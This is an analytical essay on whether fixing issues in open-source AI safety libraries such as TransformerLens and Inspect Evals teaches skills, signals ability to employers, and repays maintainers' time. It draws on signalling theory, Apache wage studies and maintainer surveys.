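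In *Google Summer of Code*, Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2019) surveyed people who took part in the programme between 2010 and 2015. Of the 1,000 students and 730 mentors they invited, 141 students and 53 mentors replied. Most students said they joined for experience and skills that would help their careers, and about 44 per cent would not have joined if they could not put the programme on their CV. Only a few aimed to become regular contributors. These answers show why students joined, but not whether they learned.

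Silva and colleagues cite interviews by Trainer and colleagues with 15 students, who said they had gained new software engineering skills. Another study by Trainer's group followed 22 students in scientific software and found that four of them (18 per cent) later became mentors. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small. Most people in Silva's own survey were not beginners, since 103 of the 141 had between two and nine years of development experience when they joined. A stronger test would compare students whom projects narrowly accepted with students whom they narrowly turned down, by giving both groups the same programming task a year later.

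Inspect Evals ran a similar, smaller programme. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week cohorts of volunteers who ported benchmarks, to keep up with new publications and to teach the volunteers. One technical project manager supervised five to ten engineers. After an onboarding week, each volunteer wrote a plan for what the port would cover, how it would score answers, and how they would check it. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before the volunteer wrote any code, and later reviewed drafts of the pull request. Volunteers also worked in pairs, each running the other's port on part of the data. The final pull request came with a report on the evaluation.

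This design gives volunteers several kinds of feedback that an outside contributor usually lacks. An outside contributor who submits a finished port may learn only in code review, after weeks of work, that they misread the paper, while a cohort member could learn this in the second or third week. A volunteer who checks a partner's port also sees a second benchmark and practises looking for other people's mistakes. Supervision was still limited, since even a full-time manager could give each of ten engineers at most four hours a week.

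Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts increased contributions while maintaining quality, but they give no outcome data on the participants, such as how many finished, what new skills they gained, or whether they later worked in AI safety. Participants probably learned from having a plan reviewed and a partner check their work, but the paper does not show how much. Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new benchmarks, so a new cohort could not end with a merged port as the earlier ones did.

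### What a week of beginner issues can teach

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gives the most specific version of this advice. Its guide for experienced software engineers who have finished its technical course suggests setting aside 20 to 40 hours, working in sessions of two to four hours, and fixing two to five "good first issues" within a week. Its example is Anthony Duong, who worked on TransformerLens for a few weekends. The guide offers no evidence for the number of hours or issues.

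The guide also calls for at least one full day of writing about the project. If that day takes 8 hours, somebody with a 20-hour budget who fixes five issues has about two and a half hours for each, and somebody with 40 hours who fixes two has 16 hours for each. In two and a half hours, a newcomer can install the tools, find the right file, correct an error message and write a test. In 16 hours, they could trace a numerical difference to its cause.

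Maintainers apply the "good first issue" label based on how hard they expect a task to be for an outsider. The first easy issue is worth doing because it teaches the contributor how to submit a change. By the third or fourth, the contributor knows the procedure, and if the Trio results carry over, they will learn more from a task on which they expect to get stuck. Such a task may not produce a merged change by the end of the week, but this matters less to someone who mainly wants to learn, since most of what they learn from the task does not depend on a merge.

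Review takes time too. At the usual pace in Inspect Evals, a pull request opened on Monday can go through two rounds of comments by Friday, while one opened on Friday gets none that week. A contributor with one week should submit something small at the start and work on a harder issue while waiting for comments.

Fixing issues gives almost no practice in choosing a research question, even with a good reviewer or years as a maintainer. Outsiders take an issue from a list, cohort volunteers worked from a roadmap of benchmarks ranked by the Inspect Evals maintainers, and maintainers respond mainly to what their users need. The cohort's written plan came closest to giving this practice, because volunteers had to decide how they would know whether their port was right, but someone else had already decided what was worth measuring. For the same week, BlueDot also lists a project in which a person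 reproduces a finding from a paper and adds one small change of their own. They have to decide which change might be interesting, and may find out that it wasn't. According to the guide, this kind of judgement takes months to develop, so a week will only be a start.

Contributors to any project can check whether they learned anything. A few days after submitting a change, they can turn off the agent, explain each part of the code from memory, and then try to extend it or fix a similar bug, much as the students in the web page experiment had to do.

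## What a merged contribution tells an employer

A contributor who has learned something from a port or an adapter still has to convince an employer who didn't see them do the work. The third premise is that outsiders can see the result of a contribution and trust it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and some have used open-source programmers as their test case.

### When an act is informative

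Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, and may not find out for some time after hiring them, so they go by what they can see. Applicants can't change some of these things, such as their age. Spence reserved the word "signal" for those they can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education.

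A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and the employer learns nothing. In Spence's example, weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a weaker applicant y and a stronger one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants don't bother with education if

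1 > 2 − y*

and stronger ones get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer then judges every applicant correctly.

Now let y be the amount of open-source work, and suppose that coding agents reduce its cost. If agents halve the cost for both groups, to y/2 and y/4, the signal still works, but y* must be between 2 and 4, so applicants have to do twice as much work to prove the same thing. If agents reduce the cost to the same amount, c × y, for both groups, weaker applicants stay out only when c × y* is above 1, and stronger ones take part only when it is below 1. No value of y* meets both conditions, so the signal fails. Easy contributions can therefore still be informative, as long as they remain easier for stronger applicants.

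Within the range of thresholds that separate stronger applicants from weaker ones, raising the threshold gives the employer no extra information and only makes the stronger applicants do more work. If safety organisations came to expect ten merged changes instead of five, applicants might do twice the work without anyone learning more about them.

Spence adds that an act can be a signal for only some jobs, because it may be easier only for people with a certain kind of ability. Someone who finds it easy to fix sandbox bugs is probably a good engineer, but may or may not be good at designing experiments.

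### Why volunteers might want an audience

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled programmers write software for free. Part of their answer was that contributions can later bring job offers, shares in companies or venture capital, as well as recognition from other programmers. They grouped these motives as the signalling incentive. According to the theory they drew on, this incentive is stronger when the relevant people can see the work, when effort makes more difference to the result, and when the result reveals more about talent.

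Open-source work seemed to show a programmer's skill better than work inside a company. Outsiders can read one person's code and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever, which they can't do with the code in a company's product. The contributor also has no boss, so there is less doubt about who deserves the credit. That holds only if the contributor wrote the code, which nobody had to question in 2002.

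Lerner and Tirole also noted that many open-source projects begin as a piece of code small enough for one person to write, so these projects give little evidence of how someone works in a team. They expected a weaker signalling incentive for tasks that help less expert users, such as technical support and keeping old code working.

### Four contributions that are hard to judge

A typo fix in a famous library puts the contributor's name beside those of well-known researchers in the project's history. It shows an employer that the applicant can get through the steps of a pull request, but it doesn't separate weak engineers from strong ones, since both can correct a spelling mistake in ten minutes. Correcting the wrong head number in Nanda's notebook is slightly better evidence, because the contributor had to read the code to notice the mistake, unless somebody else had already reported it.

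A deep bug report with no code can show skill, but employers may overlook it. Suppose someone reports that a model's logits are slightly off and traces the error to one normalisation constant. A less able person would find this much harder, and an employer can check the finding by repeating the steps. But an employer who looks only at merged changes will miss the report, because a maintainer may write the one-line fix and get the credit. The report also sits among many shallow ones. Lerner and Tirole cite an estimate that for every person who contributes code, five only report errors. The applicant has to link to the report and briefly explain why the bug was hard to find.

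A large feature looks impressive even if an agent wrote it. In Spence's terms, it signals ability only if able contributors still have an advantage when they use an agent. The web page experiment by Balepur's team suggests that they may not have much of one on simple programs, because the agent closed the accuracy gap between weaker and stronger students. On a large library feature, a strong engineer probably still does better at choosing the design, splitting the change into parts that a maintainer can review, and noticing when the agent is wrong. Most of this is invisible in the finished code, but it may show in the review thread unless an agent wrote the replies too. Some maintainers now refuse to start such a thread. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* warns that the maintainers of its main model library will probably close any pull request that looks agent-written.

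An employer hiring for a different job, one that involves directing agents through large changes, can learn something from the same merged feature, provided the applicant is open about how they made it.

A year of reviewing other people's changes is probably the best evidence of the four. A reviewer has to understand code they didn't write and persuade its author to change it. This is teamwork, so it fills the gap that Lerner and Tirole noticed. Someone could post a year of comments with an agent's help, but the maintainers would probably notice if the comments weren't useful and stop relying on them. The evidence is spread over hundreds of threads, and no employer will read them all. Employers can only use it if the project condenses it into something short, such as a title for the reviewer.

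### What employers look at

Technology companies usually assess technical ability in two steps, according to *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025). They first match résumés against the job description, then watch candidates solve programming problems in interviews. A merged contribution can help a candidate get an interview. The interview tests skill directly, so what the candidate learned while making the contribution matters more than the contribution itself.

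Employers don't seem to look closely at contributions when they first screen applicants. Marlow and Dabbish (2013), in *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring*, found that employers mostly used information that took little effort to understand. They usually went by the total amount of activity and didn't examine the contributions or the discussions around them. Yet the same employers considered the type of contribution and how a person dealt with others important for hiring. An applicant with a dozen typo fixes could therefore look better than one with a single excellent bug report. An employer could now have a language model read the threads and summarise them, which might make the details easy enough to use.

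Contributions don't seem to replace formal qualifications either. In *Giving It Away for Free?*, Orman tested whether developers use open-source work to replace the signal from a college education or to strengthen it, and found evidence that the two complement each other. Pull requests will probably help job applicants without a degree less than those with one.

### Rank and wages at Apache

The most useful numbers come from the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write widely used web server software. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) describes its ranks. The lowest is developer. Most contributors deal with the project only once, but someone who keeps making significant contributions may rise to committer and can then change the code without going through an intermediary. Higher ranks include members of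 each project's management committee and of the foundation's board.

In a later paper, Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2008), in *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation*, used surveys from November 2001 and January 2003. They analysed 147 people in the United States who had reported their wages for at least two years, 360 yearly observations in all. In simplified form, their model was

log(wage) = personal constant + a × code contributed + b × rank + other factors

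The personal constant accounts for everything about a person that doesn't change, such as intelligence, so the estimates come from changes in the same person's rank and wages over time. The other factors include work experience, schooling, job changes, and whether the person's paid job involved working on Apache. Because the model uses the logarithm of wages, a coefficient b corresponds to a proportional wage change of e^b − 1.

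| Rank | Coefficient | Wage compared with no rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −0.055 | −5% | 0.20 |
| Committer | 0.132 | +14% | 0.04 |
| Project management committee or higher | 0.257 | +29% | 0.01 |

(The paper's introduction gives the gain as 13–27 per cent, slightly less than these figures, and doesn't explain the difference.) A single accepted contribution was enough to earn the rank of developer, which made no detectable difference to wages. Nor did the number of lines of code a person had contributed or the time they spent on Apache. Hann and his co-authors conclude that employers find it hard to judge code even when anyone can read it, and rely on the judgement of people who have already assessed it.

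There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The p-value for committers implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 29 per cent, so the gain could be tiny. The method also can't tell whether employers rewarded the Apache rank or the engineer's improved skills. An engineer who got much better during those years could have earned both a promotion within Apache and a pay rise, even if no employer had heard of Apache's ranks. Only 30 per cent of the people the first survey reached answered it, and one co-author, Roy Fielding, chaired the foundation.

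In the later journal article, *All Are Not Equal* (2013), Hann, Roberts and Slaughter followed Apache programmers for six years and found a smaller wage gain from rank, of up to 18 per cent. People who managed Apache projects earned an additional premium if their paid job was in IT management. If the same holds in AI safety, maintaining an evaluation framework should count for more with a group that builds evaluations than with one hiring a research lead.

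In the safety libraries, the closest equivalents to Apache's higher ranks are being a maintainer and being listed as an author in a project's recommended citation. The Apache results suggest that a newcomer who wants a signal to employers, and not only practice, would do better to stay with one library until its maintainers give them a role than to get one change merged in each of five.

### Contributing more while looking for work

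Programmers behave as though employers were watching. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users who find a new job cut the activity that raises their reputation score by 25 per cent but their other activity by only 8 per cent, according to a paper by Xu, Nian and Cabral (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What makes geeks tick?*, 2015). If a new job only left people less time for the site, both kinds of activity should fall about equally, so the 17-point gap is a rough measure of how much they were doing for their careers.

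Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, found a similar pattern among some 22,900 GitHub developers. Those who moved for a job were about 16 per cent more active while searching for it, compared with those who relocated for other reasons.

Both studies measure what contributors expect from employers, and those expectations may be wrong. The studies also give an employer some reason to suspect that a burst of pull requests will end when the job search does. In Spence's account this doesn't matter, since a signal works because of the time and effort it takes, and the applicant need not think of it as a signal. But a maintainer who spent hours training the contributor may care a great deal.

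### When AI makes a signal cheap

AI may now be making code less useful to employers as evidence of skill, as it already has with cover letters. On Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs, an employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A letter tailored to the job used to help the employer choose, because writing one took time and skill.

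Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely each application on the site fitted the job. Employers had been willing to pay more for workers whose applications were more tailored, but this stopped after language models became available. Galdin and Silbert then modelled a market in which letters carry no information about ability. In that market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

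Cui, Dias and Ye studied an online labour platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51 per cent, and employers gave more weight to other information, including applicants' work histories.

The effect may depend on what recruiters know. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more.

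A merged pull request has an advantage over a cover letter because a maintainer had to approve the change and then maintain the code. Agents have made code easier to write, but they haven't made that approval much easier to get. If employers respond to less informative cover letters by looking at past work, as they did in the study by Cui and colleagues, merged changes should become more valuable to applicants. (That study looked at histories of paid jobs on a platform, so the comparison with volunteer code is loose.) More people would then have a career reason to submit changes, and employers would rely even more on volunteers who never agreed to screen job applicants.

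### What safety employers say

For AI safety jobs, the evidence comes from personal accounts. BlueDot's project guide says its author has spoken to several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or fast-tracked them, because of excellent projects. It also says many graduates found roles, collaborators, co-founders and funding by posting their projects.

This is one person's account of private conversations, and BlueDot runs courses and wants its readers to start projects. The guide doesn't say how many managers there were, or how many applicants with equally good projects they rejected. It also isn't specifically about merged changes, since fixing issues is only one of the three kinds of project it suggests. All three end with a long write-up, which may be what impressed the managers. A clear account of how someone traced a bug would make the work behind a deep bug report visible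 to a hiring manager, who can read it in five minutes.

### Four careers

Anthony Duong's history is the closest to what contributors are usually told to expect. He took BlueDot's March 2024 AI Alignment course and chose to fix open issues in TransformerLens for its four-week project. Duong (2024), in *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens*, describes it as his first time contributing to open source, and BlueDot lists the project among the course's top submissions. SAELens' recommended citation now names him as an author, and he later did the seven months of work on the Inspect projects. BlueDot uses him as its example but doesn't say whether an employer ever hired him because of this work.

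Bryce Meyer had been getting more involved in AI safety for about nine months when, he writes, Joseph Bloom asked at the end of March 2024 whether he might be interested in becoming the primary maintainer of TransformerLens. He began part-time in April and within a month had dealt with every open pull request. In 2025, Nanda suggested that Meyer apply for money on Manifund and personally funded two months of his work. Other supporters there praised his steady contributions, how quickly he adapted the library to new models, and his answers to users on Slack, but nobody mentioned a particular pull request.

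Jonah Larson became primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Larson had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job and heard about the library from him. He followed the development of version 3 from the summer of 2025 and began contributing that autumn.

The fourth person appears in Meyer's funding request only as Fabian, his mentee. Meyer asked for $3,000 for Fabian, who he said had been making great contributions for the past year. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, an index of activity on open-source projects, includes several pull requests from early 2025 by an account called degenfabian, which is presumably his. Two of them have the same title, "Visualize weight conversions", and the same date, with one closed and the other still open, so an employer who only totaled his pull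 requests would count that work twice.

| Person | Start | Personal link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duong | Open issues, during a course | None recorded at the start | Named as an author of SAELens |
| Meyer | A conversation | Bloom offered him the role | Primary maintainer of TransformerLens |
| Larson | An introduction to the library | Former colleague of Meyer | Primary maintainer of TransformerLens |
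| Fabian | About a year of contributions | Meyer's mentee | $3,000 in a funding request |

In three of the four cases, the opportunity came from someone who already knew the person. None of the accounts describes an employer making an offer to a stranger after reading their merged changes. Inspect Evals trained volunteers in cohorts and might have supplied such cases, but Abbas and colleagues don't say whether any of those volunteers later got jobs.

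Contributing can still help a career, because it is one way to become known to a maintainer. A maintainer who has reviewed ten of a person's changes can tell an employer how that person takes criticism and whether they come back to fix what they broke. Fabian may have become Meyer's mentee in this way, although it is unclear from the funding request whether the contributions or the mentoring came first. In Larson's case, Meyer already knew him and had seen him work on real projects, which is better evidence than a stranger's pull request could provide.

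Apache's ranks also depend on the judgement of people who know the contributor's work, but the ranks are public, so an employer who knows none of those people can still rely on their judgement. Without a public rank, an employer would need to know the maintainer or ask for a reference. The third premise therefore holds for insiders, who can see a contribution and know how to judge it, but there is only weak support for outsiders trusting a merged change on its own.

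### The contributors without a story

Success stories overstate the odds because they leave out people who fixed a few issues and got nothing further from it. Lerner and Tirole's evidence has the same weakness, since they list well-known open-source programmers who went on to commercial roles, such as Eric Allman of Sendmail and William Joy of Sun Microsystems. But for ordinary contributors, they cite Ghosh and Prakash's analysis of 3,149 projects, which found that about 76 per cent of nearly 13,000 contributors had made only one contribution and the most productive tenth had written 72 per cent of the code.

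A newcomer needs to know what share of contributors succeed, which success stories don't show. Suppose 200 people fix a few issues in a library one year and 5 of them later get jobs in AI safety. All 5 can say that they started by fixing issues, but the success rate is 2.5 per cent. Some of the 5 would probably have got jobs anyway, since experienced engineers are more likely both to contribute and to do well in interviews. If 4 out of 200 similar people who never contributed also got jobs, contributing made the difference for about one person in 200.

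To find the real odds, somebody would have to list everyone whose first change a project merged in a given year, find out what each is doing now, and compare them with similar people who didn't contribute. For TransformerLens, a small part of the answer is public. About 20 people wrote the changes that Meyer merged in his first month, April 2024. Some of them surely didn't want to run the library, but when Meyer stepped back less than two years later, Larson took over, having begun contributing after they did.

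## What outside contributions cost maintainers

When Bryce Meyer took over TransformerLens in April 2024, some people had been waiting a long time for an answer to their pull requests. They had followed the usual advice and found something to fix, but the library could not benefit from their work until a maintainer had time to read it. The fourth premise of the case for contributing is that the benefit to the project from contributions outweighs the work of handling them. Coding agents have since changed that balance, so it is easier to test the premise first on contributions written by hand.

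### Where the hours go

An outside change costs maintainers time in five ways, and even a tiny one can involve them all. Take the fix to the Inspect Evals scorer that rejected "1,000":

| Cost | What the maintainer does | For the same person's second change |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Checks that the project wants the fix and that nobody else is working on it | Less, if the contributor checks first |
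| Review | Reads the code, thinks of "1,5" and asks about it | Less |
| Teaching | Explains why the task needs a new version number | Almost none |
| Testing | Runs the benchmark on a real model and reads some answers | About the same |
| Upkeep | Answers users whose scores moved, and repairs the code when something beneath it changes | The same, unless the contributor does it |

The time a maintainer spends on a contribution depends little on the length of the change. A maintainer could fix a comma in less time than it takes to explain the project's version-number rule to a newcomer.

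Of the work a contribution creates for maintainers, upkeep lasts longest, and it is easy to forget because it starts after the contributor has left. Arcadia Impact, which ran Inspect Evals in autumn 2025, reported that changes in other people's packages could break an evaluation, as Hugging Face's move to version 4.0.0 did, or alter its behaviour without anyone noticing. Someone has to repair the evaluation even if its contributor no longer responds.

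In early 2021, Tidelift, a company that paid open-source maintainers on behalf of business users, asked nearly 400 maintainers how they divided their time. They spent about 20 per cent of it reviewing contributions and issues and answering users, compared with 24 per cent writing new code. Paid maintainers spent a smaller share of their time writing code than volunteers did (21 per cent against 29) and a larger share on other people's contributions, probably because their projects had more users.

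### Additive and extractive contributions

A thousand more people can install TransformerLens without taking anything from those who already use it, but its two maintainers can read only so many pull requests. Nadia Eghbal, who wrote the book *Working in Public* about open-source maintainers, blames their troubles on "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention". Danco (2020) quotes this line in *Making is Show Business now* and compares the situation to an overgrazed village green, with maintainers' time as the scarce resource.

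Eghbal calls a contribution extractive when the burden of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project's producers, the people who write and maintain the code. Her example is a pull request that is too complex to be worth reviewing, given how little it might add. She calls contributions that add to the project non-extractive.

The contributor's effort and the quality of the code are not part of the definition. Someone can spend forty hours on a correct, well-tested feature that hardly anybody needs, and the change will still be extractive. A short bug report that saves a maintainer an afternoon of searching is additive, even though it contains no code.

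The maintainers of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, quote Eghbal's definition in their contribution policy and turn it into a "golden rule" that the project must gain more from a change than it loses by reviewing it. Their rule is slightly more generous, since a project's gains can include its users' gains. If a contributor ports an obscure benchmark that three researchers need and the maintainers would never have written, the port saves the maintainers no time. It is extractive by Eghbal's measure, but by LLVM's it may be worth having. The wider measure seems right for libraries that exist to support research, but the reviews still take up the maintainers' time, and a project that accepts many such ports needs somebody to pay for them.

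### Ten newcomers

In a hypothetical case, ten newcomers each open a pull request, and a maintainer spends two hours on each request, 20 hours in all. She merges four, and each merged change saves the maintainers three hours of work, for a total of 12. The maintainers therefore lose 8 hours overall.

One of the ten comes back with five more changes. He now knows the conventions, so each review takes half an hour, and each change again saves three hours. The five changes save 15 hours and take 2.5 hours to review, which leaves the project 4.5 hours ahead overall.

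In general, the average gain per newcomer is

gain = m × s − r + p × k × (s − r′)

where m is the share of first changes that the maintainer merges, s is the time a merged change saves, r is the time for a first review, p is the share of newcomers who return, k is the number of changes each of them then makes, and r′ is the time for a later review. With the numbers above, the gain is −0.8 + 12.5 × p hours. It is zero when p is 0.064, or about one newcomer in sixteen.

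| Share who return | Hours gained or lost per 100 newcomers |
|---|---|
| None | −80 |
| 5 per cent | −17.5 |
| 10 per cent | +45 |
| 20 per cent | +170 |

In the example with ten newcomers, the maintainer merges nine changes and gains 4.5 hours before upkeep. If each change needs half an hour of upkeep a year, that gain is gone after the first year, unless the newcomer who returned does some of the work.

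An average newcomer who makes one change and leaves takes up more of the project's time than they save, but maintainers used to accept this because the few who stay make up for the loss. According to the LLVM policy, maintainers would often review every change that strangers sent, because sending one was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor.

### How many newcomers stay

Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa examined the histories of 275 popular GitHub projects in *More Common Than You Think* and found that 48.98 per cent of contributors had made only one commit (a recorded change to the code). These people made only 1.73 per cent of all commits. A project's history contains only accepted changes, so the count omits people whose one attempt was never accepted, along with the reviews of those attempts.

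Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani (2026), in *Do Good, Stay Longer?*, compared 185 conventional projects with 190 that have a social purpose, such as software for health workers. In the median conventional project, 56.6 per cent of contributors made one commit and left, compared with 25.1 per cent in the median social-purpose project. They report that social-purpose projects keep contributors at 2.2 times the rate of conventional ones, but 2.2 is the ratio of the shares who left. The shares who came back are 74.9 and 43.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. Far fewer contributors reached the core, the smallest group of people who together wrote 80 per cent of the commits. Within a year, 4.98 per cent of contributors to conventional projects and 7.25 per cent of contributors to social-purpose projects had joined it.

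AI safety libraries have a social purpose too, but newcomers who fix issues in order to get hired probably behave more like contributors to conventional projects, and so may not stay. Ouf and his co-authors cite earlier research in which contributors to social-purpose projects cared more about the effect on society than about their careers.

Older studies give similar figures. *A Simple NLP-based Approach to Support Onboarding and Retention in Open Source* (2018) cites research on the mailing lists of four large projects, in which 77 per cent of newcomers got an answer to their problem but only about one in 17 stayed. At that rate, the project in the example would lose 5 hours per 100 newcomers, which is close to breaking even. The agreement is partly luck, because the example's hours are invented and the newcomers in the research had written messages but not necessarily sent code. Someone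 who stays for years will also make far more than five changes. Still, when a realistic share of newcomers return, a modest change in review time or in the number who stay can determine whether newcomers save the project more time than they take.

Programmes that recruit newcomers might make them more likely to stay and become core contributors. In *Same Project, Different Start*, Ouf and Guizani (2026) matched each of 2,001 people who had joined a project through an event with someone who had joined the same project independently and made a similar number of commits. The events included Google Summer of Code and Hacktoberfest, which offers rewards for pull requests but no mentor. In the event group, 12.1 per cent became core contributors and the median stay was 8.2 months, compared with 9.6 per cent and 4.8 months in the other group.

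These rates are higher than the ones above partly because everyone in the study had made at least three commits. The gap in length of stay may also be exaggerated, because Ouf and Guizani excluded from the comparison group anyone who had been active while the events were running. Many of these events recur every year, so the rule may have removed volunteers who contributed year-round.

Mentored newcomers reached the core most often (14.0 per cent), but half of them had left after 5.9 months. Ouf and Guizani think many depended on the programme's structure and stopped when it ended. Other researchers found that people who went through Mozilla's onboarding programmes were half as likely as others to stay long-term. Mentoring takes more of a maintainer's time and effort than any other kind of help, so these results matter for a project like Inspect Evals, whose cohorts lasted only five weeks.

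How people contribute in their first three months is a clue to how long they will stay. Those who began with a burst of activity that soon faded stayed a median of 8 months, compared with 13 or 14 for those who worked steadily or on and off. BlueDot's suggested week of fixing beginner issues looks a lot like the start of such a burst. It may teach the contributor something, but a maintainer who receives five small pull requests in one week has little reason to expect more.

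### A backlog and an appeal for pay

By Meyer's own account, he and the volunteers addressed every open pull request in his first month and merged around 30 changes from around 20 people. The changes added support for Mixtral and Llama 3, which researchers wanted to study. If each pull request had taken the two hours in the example, the 30 merged ones would have taken about 60 hours, a large part of a part-time maintainer's month. The issue tracker was still full of reports that nobody had dealt with, and sorting them was his next job.

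By 2025 Meyer needed money to continue, and he asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months' work or $30,000 to cover the rest of the year. At 40 hours a week, the two-month figure comes to about $29 an hour, so a two-hour review of a newcomer's pull request costs about $58. One supporter pointed out that over 500 public code repositories relied on the package, including some from METR and Meta's research group. Neel Nanda paid for the two months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

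The money was meant for the new way of loading models that became version 3, so Meyer was in effect asking donors to fund a redesign that would make future contributions less work to accept.

Inspect Evals had more money but still fell short of its goals. Its managers at Arcadia Impact wanted to cover the benchmarks that safety researchers need, make them reliable enough for those researchers, and respond to people quickly. Covering more benchmarks makes it harder to respond quickly. Users and contributors both increased during 2025, and the extra work was often reviewing pull requests.

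The managers promised contributors a first reply to a pull request within three days and further replies within 24 hours. From past data, they estimated that meeting these standards at least 80 per cent of the time took 68 hours of engineers' time, and they expected to have fewer than 45. They don't give the period, but it is presumably a week, since they had funding for 1.2 full-time staff, or 45 hours a week at 37.5 hours each. If so, the project needed almost two full-time engineers to reply to contributors on time.

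They had asked for three full-time posts. UK AISI's contract for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000, now including value added tax, and cut the team from 1.5 posts to 1.2. Arcadia Impact therefore asked donors for another $50,000 and warned that it might otherwise have to cut engineers' hours, which would stop most reviews and bug fixes. Nanda gave the last $20,000. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 from a budget for such grants and thought a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

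Both projects depended on a few donors, not all of them specialists. Nanda wrote that evaluations are not his field and that he had relied partly on endorsements of Inspect Evals. Reviewing newcomers' pull requests depends on grants that last a few months.

### Unpaid maintainers

Most maintainers elsewhere have no such funding. Grams (2024), in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, reports that 60 per cent of the more than 400 maintainers Tidelift surveyed in mid-2024 called themselves unpaid hobbyists. This group included the 16 per cent of all respondents who did not want to be paid. Of the unpaid maintainers, 61 per cent worked alone on their projects, compared with 26 per cent of the paid, so an unpaid maintainer usually has nobody to share reviews with. TransformerLens has two maintainers, and much more famous software often has no more than that. Tom's Hardware's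 *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report on 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

Sponsorship is growing, but the average recipient gets little. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source maintainers still work underfunded as sponsorship crosses $100 million* (2026), GitHub's sponsorship programme has passed on more than $100 million since 2019 and supports over 70,000 maintainers and organisations. That averages about $1,400 each over seven years, and most have probably received less because a few popular projects pull the average up.

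Maintainers seem to mind the lack of pay and thanks more than the hours. When Tidelift asked what they disliked about the work, 50 per cent chose the lack of pay and 48 per cent chose feeling underappreciated (Grams, 2024, *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*). Only 17 per cent said that the work took too much of their time, down from 31 per cent in 2021. Sixty per cent had quit or considered quitting.

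Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 58 per cent of respondents had quit or thought about quitting, and 44 per cent of those gave burnout as a reason. That is about a quarter of everyone who answered. Competing priorities and loss of interest were more common reasons. People who feel strongly may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the figures may be skewed.

In *Burnout in Open Source*, which draws on interviews and online discussions, the psychology researcher Heath names workload as one of six causes of burnout. The others are difficulty getting paid, unrewarding maintenance work, hostile behaviour, an excessive sense of responsibility and pressure to prove oneself. One of her four remedies is to grow the community. Newcomers therefore take up maintainers' time, but they are also the only people who might one day take over some of the work.

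### What projects get back

Maintainers who accept one-off changes mostly seem glad of them. Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa asked 64 of them about the benefits and problems. Sixteen mentioned that small issues got solved quickly, and 13 that newcomers found bugs nobody else would have noticed. Twelve mentioned the time spent on reviews and 5 mentioned code that goes unmaintained, while 10 saw no notable problems. Only about one in ten of the maintainers they wrote to replied, and those who had given up in frustration may have been among those who didn't.

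The one-off changes were more substantial than their reputation suggests. In a random sample of 384, 30 per cent fixed bugs, 29 per cent corrected documentation and 19 per cent added features. Three quarters of the bug fixes had no matching issue on the project's page. The maintainers had never heard of some of these bugs, so they could not have asked for the fixes. The hours in the worked example leave out this benefit. If an outsider had noticed the wrong rotary constant for Llama 3.1 in TransformerLens a month earlier, the maintainers would have saved hardly any time, but researchers would have had correct results for that month.

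People who only use the software can also help. In support of Arcadia Impact's appeal, Art O'Cathain, an engineer at UK AISI, wrote that bug reports and feature requests from Inspect Evals users had been very useful in guiding development of Inspect itself.

A newcomer who becomes a maintainer helps the project far more than the returning contributor in the example. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years' experience, volunteered for Arcadia Impact's engineering group in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer on contract in January 2025. By autumn 2025 he was working 20 to 30 hours a week. If he spent at least five of those on reviews, it took him less than two weeks to make up for the 8 hours that the ten invented newcomers took. Martin Woodward, a vice-president at GitHub, says in IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) that maintainers keep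 teaching people in the hope that a small percentage will stay and perhaps take over the project, as somebody eventually did with an email library of his.

The fourth premise therefore often held for a project's newcomers as a group, if the project kept enough of them, but often did not hold for a newcomer who submitted a single change for practice.

### How to cost less

Individual contributors can change this. Even if none of the ten newcomers in the example returned, the maintainer would recover the time spent on them if each first review took 72 minutes instead of two hours. With two-hour reviews, the maintainer would come out slightly ahead if they could merge seven of the ten changes.

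Asking maintainers first is the easiest way to raise the share of pull requests they merge. In *What are quasi-contributors and how common are them?*, Pinto asked people why their pull requests had failed, and the most common answer was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Maintainers most often said that the project didn't need the change, and next most often that the contributor hadn't followed the guidelines. Contributors could prevent many of these failures by searching the open pull requests and sending the maintainers a short message, and others by running the project's checks before submitting.

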